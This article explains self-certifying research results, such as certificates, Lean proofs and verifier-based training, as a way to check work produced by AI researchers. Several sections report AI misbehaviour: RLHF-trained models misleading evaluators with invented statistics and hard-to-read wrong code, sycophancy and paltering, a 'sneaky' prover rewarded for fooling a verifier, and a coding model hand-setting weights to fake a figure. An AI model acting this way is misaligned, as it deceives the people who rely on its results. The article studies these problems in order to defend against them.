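# Training AI Researchers to Produce Results That Certify Themselves

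## What is a self-certifying result, and how does it differ from a persuasive argument?

A self-certifying result is a research output that comes with a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple procedure confirm the result is correct. A reader who runs the procedure does not have to trust the person or AI that produced the result. A persuasive argument instead gives reasons that the reader must judge, often in a hurry and with less knowledge of the subject than the author has.

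The difference now matters in practice because AI systems do research. These AI researchers are mostly language models that write code, run experiments and report what they found. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Performance is uneven, according to OpenAI's November figures, relayed in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. People at OpenAI still set the priorities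 and judge which results to pursue, so someone has to tell the good results from the bad ones, and the write-up is a poor guide.

### Certifying algorithms

Computer scientists developed self-certifying results for ordinary software long before language models. The standard survey, *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), begins with the usual case, in which a program takes an input x and returns an answer y, and the user cannot tell whether a bug has made y wrong. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness w, which serves as the certificate. A separate program, the checker, takes x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct answer for x.

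The approach owes much to a bug in LEDA, a popular library of graph and geometry algorithms run by Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher. From 1991 the library included a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a planar drawing of it. The published algorithm was correct, but they had implemented it wrongly, and it took them some days to find the mistake. They concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form its user can easily check. A planarity test, for example, should supply an embedding in the plane if the graph is planar, and otherwise point to a copy of one of two small forbidden graphs inside it.

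The greatest common divisor makes a smaller example, and one can follow it to the end. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 is 21. Suppose a program returns 21 and nothing else. The user can divide, and finds that 252 = 21 × 12 and 105 = 21 × 5, so 21 is certainly a common divisor. Nothing yet rules out a larger one. The extended Euclidean algorithm, which is the certifying version, therefore also returns two integers, −2 and 5, and with them the equation

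252 × (−2) + 105 × 5 = −504 + 525 = 21.

Now take any whole number d that divides both 252 and 105. Then 252 = d × m and 105 = d × n for some whole numbers m and n. Putting these into the equation gives

21 = d × m × (−2) + d × n × 5 = d × (5n − 2m).

So every common divisor d divides 21 and is therefore at most 21. Since 21 is itself a common divisor, it is the greatest.

The checker has to do two divisions, two multiplications, an addition and a comparison. The check doesn't depend on how −2 and 5 were found. The algorithm finds them by repeated division (252 leaves remainder 42 on division by 105, and 105 leaves 21 on division by 42) and then works backwards through the remainders, but a lucky guess would do just as well. So would a different witness, such as 3 and −7, since 252 × 3 + 105 × (−7) is also 21. No witness can make a wrong answer pass. If a buggy program returned 7, the division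 test would pass, but no pair of integers could satisfy the equation, because every sum of a multiple of 252 and a multiple of 105 is a multiple of 21.

This is why the author can be as opaque as one likes. Mehlhorn points out, in slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, that one may keep the program secret and publish only the checker. McConnell and colleagues insist that the user must still understand why w proves y, because a short checker that nobody understands would just be another program to trust. In the divisor example, the user needs to understand the two-line argument about d, but not the separate theorem that suitable integers exist for every pair of numbers.

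### What the check rests on

*Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, by Namjoshi and Zuck, defines the terms formally. A specification states precisely what is being checked, as a set of pairs (x, y) of inputs and their acceptable answers. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false result, meaning that whenever it accepts an input x, an answer y and a witness w, the pair (x, y) belongs to the specification. It is complete if every correct pair has some witness that it will accept. Soundness is the essential property, but a checker that rejects everything is sound and useless, so a checker should also be as complete as possible.

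Soundness is relative to the specification, which can fall short of what people meant. When specifying a sorting program, for example, it is natural to require that the output be in non-decreasing order, but a program that returned the number 1 over and over would satisfy that. The specification also has to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input. Checking this second condition from scratch is about as hard as sorting, so Namjoshi and Zuck have the program supply a witness, a table recording where each output element stood in the input. The checker can then confirm both conditions in time proportional to the length of the list. A witness would not help if someone forgot to include the second condition in the specification.

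The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a check to mean anything, including the checker, the compiler that translated it and the hardware that runs it. McConnell and colleagues recall a version of the Pentium chip whose division hardware had an incomplete lookup table. A divisor check that relied on this hardware could go wrong even if its code was correct. The trusted base can also include mathematics. The certificate for a non-planar graph is convincing only to someone who accepts that the two forbidden graphs cannot be drawn without crossings. No trusted base is ever empty, but running several independent checkers on the same certificate is a partial remedy, which is possible because a certificate depends only on the specification.

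A certificate also establishes only that one answer to one input is correct, whereas a proof that the program is correct would cover every answer. Because a certificate covers less, it takes less work to produce. Namjoshi and Zuck compare two efforts on the same kind of compiler transformation, about 1,000 lines of code. A full proof of correctness took roughly 10,000 lines of proof script and more than a person-year of expert work. Making the transformation issue a certificate on each run took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks.

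### Finding and checking

For the divisor problem, finding the answer is nearly as easy as checking it. A witness is much more valuable when finding is far harder than checking. Suppose we want to know whether a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables has an assignment that makes it true. There are 2^100 assignments, about 10^30, and a naive search might have to try them all. Practical solvers use more sophisticated methods, which are intricate enough that subtle bugs are a real worry. Yet anyone can confirm a proposed assignment by substituting it into the formula once. The extreme case is whether a computer program ever stops. If it does, the number of steps it takes is a witness, because a checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it stops. But no algorithm can, for every program, either find that number or report that none exists.

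Certificates suit an author of unknown reliability because the author does the hard, creative, error-prone part and the reader only has to do the easy part. Some claims lack this asymmetry. An author can show that a network has a route visiting every node exactly once by exhibiting the route. To show that no such route exists, the author could list every path and observe that each fails, but as Namjoshi and Zuck remark, this is neither concise nor elegant, and the author would still have to prove the list complete. Fields of research differ greatly in how often their claims resemble the first case.

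AI researchers can deliver four main kinds of checkable artifact. A formal proof is written in a language that a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, can check step by step. An exploit, or proof of concept, is an input or program that triggers a claimed security flaw when someone runs it. A test runs a program on chosen inputs, and a test oracle decides whether the output is right. An executable demonstration is code that regenerates a reported result on the reader's own machine. Not all of these meet the standard of the divisor example. Tests do not, because a program that passes could still fail on an untried input.

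### Why fluent prose is weak evidence

The only check on an argument in prose is its reader. That might be tolerable if good writing were a sign of good work, as it sometimes is among people. Language models make it a less reliable sign, and one common way of training them may make it less reliable still. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then train the first model to raise its predicted rating. This rewards the model for outputs that people are likely to approve of, which can be incorrect. A model that scores well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure is reward hacking.

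Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the gap with human subjects, using two tasks for which they had the right answers. In one, a model read a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens, or word-pieces, on average), picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences from ChatBotArena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded solutions that passed the two simplest available tests. This resembled how human evaluators checked programs in a pilot study, where they mostly wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

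The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. They judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Correctness barely moved in any of the three setups. The evaluators' verdicts did:

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
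|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the outputs produced after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the finding. The outputs themselves had changed. Before training, bad arguments sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After training, they were consistent, and their invented statistics looked authoritative. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose, and the remaining errors fooled people far less often. The same concern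 motivates later work that trains models to prove their answers to a checker.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since cast serious doubt on the experiment. While going through the code to build on it, they found that the software had cut the passages in the reading task to 482 tokens. Using a language model to compare the versions, they estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all. A model trained this way cannot learn to be right, and in their rerun of the original setup it ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time. They then repaired the general-reward setup by giving both models the full passages, using a newer base model, and adding reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%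 and the reward hacking disappeared. Oddly, it was also absent when they restored the truncation but kept the other changes, though accuracy then stayed close to chance. The original effect therefore looks fragile as well as inflated.

That removes much of the support for the 2024 paper's main claim, which depended on the training setup being standard. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they repaired only one of the three setups. In programming, they found milder truncation, affecting roughly a third of the problem statements, and did not establish how much of the effect it explains. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators have the same limitation. The safest reading is that when the source of the reward cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, training can make answers more persuasive without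 making them more correct. This is a concern for research because a reviewer who has not rerun the experiment often cannot make that distinction either.

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general worry, and they note that training on feedback from users, as opposed to paid annotators, has produced misleading behaviour in deployed products. Other work also supports this worry. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of responses given top satisfaction ratings rose to more than 80%. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became more frequent on a benchmark called Marketplace. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data tilts the reward, and then the model's behaviour, towards uncritical agreement.

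An example from economic theory is closer to what AI researchers hand over. In June 2026, Koren gave the same language model one open problem about university grading under three working arrangements (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026). In the first, the model wrote a proof in a single careful pass. In the second, a different company's model tried to refute each claim while simulations ran alongside. In the third, a team of agents had to flag every gap and get past a reviewer. The single pass produced the cleanest document, ready to drop into a paper, but it was the only one with no outside check. The team's output was rough and full of flags. In Koren's words, "polish is not rigor", because a model's prose is equally fluent whether or not anyone has verified the claim. Koren notes that this is only one problem and three documents, so it shows that a document's polish may not match how well it was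 checked, but not how often this happens.

The refuting model caught three false claims that had looked like theorems. One was that a property holds in every sample, when it holds only on average, and a small counterexample disproved it. The refuter was also unreliable, and many of its objections were wrong. Koren's rule was to accept no objection without checking the algebra, and the valid ones came with a concrete counterexample or a specific step that did not follow. Like the −2 and 5 in the divisor problem, a counterexample can be checked directly, so it didn't matter that it came from a model Koren had good reason to distrust.

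## How are models trained to satisfy a checker instead of a judge?

In reinforcement learning, developers have a model produce many outputs, score each one with a number called the reward, and adjust the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The procedure is much the same wherever the reward comes from. In RLHF, the reward comes from a judge, usually a second model that predicts human ratings. A verifiable reward comes from a checker and is typically 1 if the checker accepts the output and 0 if it rejects it.

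### What each reward favours

Suppose a model receives a problem x and returns an answer y with some supporting text, which may be an argument or a certificate. Its expected reward splits into two parts, according to whether y is right. With a judge who gives scores between 0 and 1, it is

Pr[right] × (mean score when right) + Pr[wrong] × (mean score when wrong).

With a checker, it is

Pr[right] × Pr[accept, given right] + Pr[wrong] × Pr[accept, given wrong].

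The formulas differ only in their last factor. For the checker, this is the chance of accepting a wrong answer, which soundness keeps at zero whatever the model learns to write, but nothing keeps the judge's mean score for wrong answers low.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and its judge approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. If the model improves until it is right 80% of the time, the reward rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The reward also rises to 0.80 if the model is still right only half the time but gets 70% of its wrong answers approved, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80. Because both changes earn the same reward, training will drift towards whichever is easier to reach. Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey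 of AI systems that do research, reports that the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, could not rely on GPT-4 to separate the agent's correct outcomes from its flawed ones.

With a sound checker, the second term is zero, so the reward can rise in only two ways. The model can be right more often, or it can supply a valid certificate more often when it is right. The drawback is that a true answer gets no reward if the model can't certify it.

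### Self-Proving models

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) worked out a general theory of such training in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. Their checker, which they call a verifier, receives x and y, then sends the model a query and reads the reply in each of a fixed number of rounds before it accepts or rejects. A plain certificate is the simplest case, with one message from the model and no queries.

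The checker must still be complete and sound, but soundness now means that the probability of a prover getting it to accept a wrong answer is at most a small number s, called the soundness error. This must hold for every input and every prover, even one that has unlimited computing power and has read the checker's code.

The *verifiability* of a model is the probability that the checker accepts, taken over inputs from a given distribution, the model's answers and any random choices in the exchange. A model is β-Self-Proving if its verifiability is at least β. Such a model is right with probability at least β − s, because the checker accepts with probability at least β and the probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted is at most s.

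Ordinary accuracy is an average, so it doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct. If a model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks and returns 42 for Bob's exam question, Bob still doesn't know whether 42 is right. Verifiability is also an average, which measures how often Bob can expect a proof, but soundness holds for each input. A model with poor verifiability therefore wastes Bob's time with rejected proofs but rarely misleads him.

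The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on how often the model is wrong and on s, the checker's maximum chance of accepting a wrong answer. If a model is wrong on 99% of inputs and s is 1%, wrong answers could make up nearly half of what the checker accepts. Repeating the check with fresh random queries quickly reduces s, and for many certificates, including the one for divisors, s is zero.

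Amit and colleagues give two training methods. In one, Transcript Learning, the developer collects transcripts of exchanges that the checker accepted, each containing an input, an answer and a proof, and trains the model to imitate them token by token. If an efficient algorithm exists, it can supply these transcripts. Otherwise, the developer can sometimes choose a solution first and build a problem around it, though the model may then learn the quirks of the construction instead of how to reason.

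This method raises the probability that the model reproduces one particular accepted transcript. That probability is a lower bound on verifiability, because other transcripts might also pass. For example, if the training data used the coefficients −2 and 5 to certify the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105, the model would get no credit for 3 and −7, although the checker would accept either pair.

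Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) gives credit for both. The model produces its own transcript t, the checker decides, and the developer updates the model only if the checker accepted. To see why this works, write p(t) for the probability of a transcript under the current model and Acc(t) for the checker's decision, 1 or 0. Verifiability is the sum of p(t) × Acc(t) over all transcripts. The gradient of p(t) with respect to the model's parameters equals p(t) times the gradient of log p(t), so

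gradient of verifiability = average of Acc(t) × (gradient of log p(t)),

where the average runs over transcripts that the model itself generates. The checker appears only as a factor of 0 or 1, so it can be any program at all, and nobody has to differentiate it. But if the model never produces an acceptable transcript, every term is zero and it learns nothing. A checker also gives no guidance partway through. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest starting with imitation, until the model succeeds some of the time, and then switching to reinforcement.

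They tested this on greatest common divisors, with a very small language model (6.3 million parameters) and pairs of integers up to 10,000. The certificate was the pair of integers described in the previous section. They measured performance on 1,000 pairs that the model had not seen in training:

| Training method | Correct answer | Correct answer with valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
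| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain imitation, the model gave the right divisor but failed to prove it on more than a third of the inputs. Finding the answer and proving it are evidently separate skills, even for a task this simple. RLVF helped, but the paper reports that it took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for imitation. The paper gives the starting point for the gain as 40% in one place and 48% in another.

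Including worked steps in the training transcripts helped most. For the last row, the transcripts included the first few intermediate results of the Euclidean algorithm. A simple program removes these results before the proof reaches the checker. The model also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the transcripts showed, so it had not merely learned to copy out the algorithm.

These experiments are still far from research. Each model handled a single task, which Amit and colleagues list as a limitation. But the reinforcement method spread widely under the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which adds a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Much RLVR compares the model's final answer with a stored answer key. This makes the reward verifiable during training, but the model doesn't produce a certificate, so a user with a new problem and no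 answer key must trust the model.

### The training loop of a theorem prover

Formal mathematics avoids that difficulty because the reader receives the same proof that earned the reward. The checker is a proof assistant such as Lean, in which a proof is usually a series of *tactics*, instructions such as "use induction on n" that turn the current goal into simpler goals until none remain.

AlphaProof, announced in Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), made this kind of training famous. The loop runs as follows:

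1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the system ended up with a training pool of some 80 million formal problems.
2. A second model searches for a proof or a disproof of each statement by proposing tactics.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. Developers train the model further on the proofs that passed.
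5. The improved model tries again, and now reaches problems that were too hard before.

Allowing disproofs helps because automatic translation makes mistakes. A mistranslated problem may well be false, but it is still a precise statement, and disproving it is as useful for training as proving a true one. For the competition itself, people translated the problems by hand.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, though some solutions took up to three days and the contestants had nine hours. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of each problem and ran the same loop on them until it found a full solution to the original. The loop doesn't need an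 answer key, because Lean can check a proof of a problem that nobody has solved before.

DeepMind did not release the system's code or data, but *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, October 2026) presents an open system of the same type, which shows the loop in more detail. Before any reinforcement learning, Kripner and Straka trained a small model on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, and then on about 258,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs. Without this preparation, the model would hardly ever produce a valid tactic, so it would almost never receive a reward.

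The model then attempts problems from a pool of about 97,000 machine-translated statements. At each point it reads the open goals and proposes several tactics. Lean runs them immediately, and the system discards any that fail. A tactic may split a goal in two, as induction does with its base case and inductive step. The system can work on the parts separately, but it has to prove both. When there are several candidate tactics for the same goal, only one has to succeed. A second output of the model, the critic, estimates how many more steps a goal needs, which steers the search towards promising branches.

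The reward is −d, where d is the depth of the finished proof tree, so shallower proofs get a higher reward. The developers store successful proofs and draw further training examples from them. The model learns little from problems it always or never solves, so the system tries those less often and concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

NanoProof's final model came after 45 hours of reinforcement learning on one machine with eight graphics processors, while two other machines ran Lean. It solved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad and undergraduate mathematics, when allowed 16 attempts at each. NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. Kripner and Straka acknowledge that other systems score much higher, citing 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 99.6% for Seed-Prover, both of which start from large language models.

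They also found that the interface between their system and Lean sometimes accepted invalid proofs. They fixed this, and they verify every proof again as a standalone Lean file. Training rewards whatever the installed checker accepts, which may differ from what the checker was designed to accept.

A prover may no longer need special training. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) contrasts the AlphaProof line with systems that give an unmodified general-purpose language model access to Lean. One of these, Numina-Lean-Agent, uses Anthropic's Claude Code. It solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), while Seed-Prover 1.5, whose developers trained it to use tools such as Lean, solved 11.

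Research problems give a similar picture. In May 2026, Chaudhuri and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), reported that their best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that simply alternated between writing a proof and running Lean managed the same nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. So a good part of the benefit comes from having the checker available while the model works, whether or not it supplied the reward in training. (General models have had plenty of verifiable rewards in their own training, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

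Formal proof is now also used to verify working software. In November 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that AlphaProof Code agents had written more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a figure of about 6.5 million lines and notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

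### Training prose to be checkable

Most arguments are not written in Lean, and translating them takes a lot of work. Two published designs instead train models to write ordinary prose that another model can check.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models on grade-school math problems with known answers. The smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a written solution was correct. The larger model was then trained to write solutions that convinced the verifier. It was rewarded for convincing correct solutions in a "helpful" role and for convincing incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated. The sneaky role was meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses so that the next version could learn to correct them.

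Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. Although no human took part in the training, people with little time to check became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct final answers, the model solved more problems, but its solutions became harder to follow. Training for checkability achieved only about half of that gain in accuracy, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax.

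The game also gives up soundness. Its verifier is a neural network, and resisting one sneaky opponent doesn't guarantee that it will resist another. Amit and colleagues, who use hand-written programs as checkers, place the game in the same theoretical family as Self-Proving models because neither requires the trained prover to succeed on every input.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, applied the approach to olympiad-level proofs. It was designed to address the limits of answer keys, which can't detect faulty reasoning that reaches the right number and can't grade proofs. DeepSeek had experts grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a verifier to predict the grade and list the faults. The verifier could still give a bad proof the right grade while citing faults that were not there, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the listed faults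 were real and included its verdict in the verifier's reward. As scored by that model, the quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale up to 1.

The developers then trained the proof-writing model against the verifier. The model had to write a proof and a critical assessment of it, and about a quarter of its reward depended on the assessment's accuracy. A flawed proof therefore received a higher reward if the model pointed out the gap than if it marked the proof complete. As the proofs became harder to grade, the developers replaced most of the expert grading with the combined verdicts of many verifier runs.

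The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, solving five of six. Given a large computing budget, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These are impressive results for a system without a formal checker. But the reader receives a proof and a self-assessment, both in prose, and if all the models share a blind spot, nothing in the loop will reveal it. The self-assessment helps a reader decide where to look for errors, but it is not a certificate in the sense of the divisor example.

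### Faraday and the replication of papers

A replication of an experiment is harder to score than a proof. Papers leave out details, a replication on a small budget has to be scaled down, and an agent can draw a figure that looks right without having run the experiment. Falck, Sabri and colleagues nonetheless trained an agent, Faraday, on this task (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, August 2026).

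Each of the 310 tasks blanks out one figure of results from one of 100 well-known papers. The agent reads the paper without the figure and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to produce its own version. Faraday is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, and it delegates the programming to a much larger one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so training concentrated on deciding what to run and whether to believe the results.

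The reward came from a rubric that a language model wrote for each task. The model did not see the original figure, so that the rubric would concern the paper's claims rather than the figure's axis ranges. The criteria covered resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper describes, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity. The agent never saw the rubric. Another model, the judge, had ten minutes to inspect the agent's code, its full record of actions and the original figure, and could rerun the code. It scored each criterion from 0 to 1, and the average became the reward. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged three judgements for each attempt. The judge also estimated how much each of the agent's turns had contributed, so that training could credit the useful ones.

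This is a judge in the sense of the first formula, although a well-equipped one. To test how well it agrees with people, the researchers paid 20 machine-learning specialists to rank attempts and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 no relation and −1 reversed order. The judge agreed with itself at 0.66 and with the experts at 0.19, while the experts agreed with each other at only 0.30. The researchers had picked tasks on which their judge disagreed most with a simpler one, which probably lowered agreement. Still, a reward this loosely tied to expert opinion leaves a lot of room for a model to learn what the judge scores highly rather than what experts value.

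According to the same judge, Faraday beat both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the unseen tasks, which came from papers applying AI to other sciences. Its average score on the unseen tasks was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Automatically rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds did not close the gap. The researchers also showed experts 41 comparisons in which the judge had given Faraday a clear lead, and the experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29. Because the experts saw only those cases, the result shows that the judge's strong preferences are often right, but not that experts prefer Faraday in general.

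Individual runs may be more informative than the averages. In one task, a network had to learn precise timing. When training failed to converge, the coding model started to set the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the figure without testing anything. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly.

### Does the training carry over to work that nobody can check?

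There is little published evidence on whether training on checkable tasks also improves a model's judgement on fuzzy tasks, where success has no clear criterion, and the results are mixed. If it does, developers could train models on proofs and programs and get better research in general.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They examined more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning, and found that most of those with large gains in mathematics did not carry them over to other areas. They then trained one base model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers preserved or improved performance in other areas, whereas imitating worked solutions often damaged it. This favours verifiable rewards over imitation, but the other areas, such as following instructions and answering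 questions about a conversation, also had automatic scoring, so the study shows transfer from one kind of checkable task to another.

Faraday offers indirect evidence that skill at checkable work does not fully carry over to fuzzy tasks. Falck and colleagues describe existing agents as heavily trained on well-specified problems, and cite a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues in which leading agents were good engineers but struggled with the scientific side of replication. Faraday, a much smaller model, improved on such agents after training directly on the fuzzy task. If their skill had carried over fully, there should have been little room for improvement. The comparison is not clean, however, because Faraday could use GPT-5.5 and had trained against the same judge that scored the results.

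Falck and colleagues also tested Faraday on 20 invented tasks. A language model created each one by changing either the dataset or the claim of a published figure, so there was no original result to copy. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. Both training and testing relied on a judge, and the researchers caution that they never compared the judge's verdicts on invented tasks with those of human experts.

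## What does a formal proof certify, and what must a reader still check?

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument, down to the axioms of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check all of it. If the check succeeds, the formal statement follows from the axioms. The reader still has to find out whether the formal statement is the theorem the author announced, and whether the check was done properly.

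Formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. Autoformalisation, in which an AI system reads an ordinary paper and writes the formal proof, became practical in 2026. In March, the company Math Inc. used it to produce about 500,000 lines for the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions. By the autumn, AI systems had written proofs more than 20 times as long, which nobody will read in full.

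### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, is a programming language in which statements and proofs are both code. Here is the argument about common divisors from the first section, written as a Lean theorem:

```
theorem divides_21 (d : ℤ) (h₁ : d ∣ 252) (h₂ : d ∣ 105) : d ∣ 21 := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h₁
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := h₂
  use 5 * n - 2 * m
  linear_combination 5 * hn - 2 * hm
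```

The top line is the statement that if an integer d divides both 252 and 105, then d divides 21. The other four lines are the proof. The two that begin with `obtain` turn the assumptions into the equations 252 = d × m and 105 = d × n. The next line gives 5n − 2m as the number to multiply by d to get 21, and the last line derives this by subtracting twice the first equation from five times the second.

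Each of these lines is a tactic, and running the tactics builds a much more detailed object called a proof term. Lean gives every expression a type. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number", and a proof's type is the statement it proves. A proof that P implies Q is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. A proof that something holds for every n is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof for that n. Lean can therefore check a proof by checking that every function in the term receives an input of the right type. This is tedious but mechanical, and it works the same way for a proof of five lines or five million.

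The kernel, a small part of Lean, does this final check and plays the same role as the divisor checker. If the tactic `linear_combination` had a bug, or an AI had picked it at random, the worst outcome would be a term that the kernel rejects.

Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for proofs nobody has written yet. *The Math Is Haunted*, on the blog overreacted, introduces the language with a theorem that 2 = 2 whose entire proof is `sorry`. Lean would accept the same placeholder, with a warning, as a proof that 2 = 3. Mathematicians use it to sketch a long argument before filling in the details, but a theorem that depends on a placeholder anywhere is unproved.

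Lean implements `sorry` as an extra axiom. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms. Propositional extensionality treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The axiom of choice picks an element from any type that has one. The third axiom covers quotients, which group related objects together, and makes the objects in each group equal (as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction). Anyone can declare further axioms, including false ones, and a proof that uses them guarantees its theorem only if they are true.

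These axioms, along with Lean's rules, have about the same strength as ZFC, the standard set theory, plus an assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals exist. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes that the usual operations cannot reach from smaller ones. Werner and Carneiro had already shown that if either system is free of contradictions, so is the other. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), by Bresolin and Mamino, proves the finer result that the two systems have exactly the same theorems among statements of second-order arithmetic, which concern whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts that version of set theory can therefore accept Lean's logic and need only worry about the software.

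A formal proof does not show whether a theorem is worth having. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project in 2024 to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. His guide to AI-generated proofs, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, contains a two-line attempt to state the theorem. The first line names it and declares it to be a proposition. The second, with superscripts in place of Lean's carets, is

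∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This statement compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive integers, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The code compiles because a statement only has to be grammatical, with every expression of the right type. One can also define the statement 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean. A proof is a separate piece of code, and no proof of Buzzard's statement will compile unless something is wrong with Lean itself.

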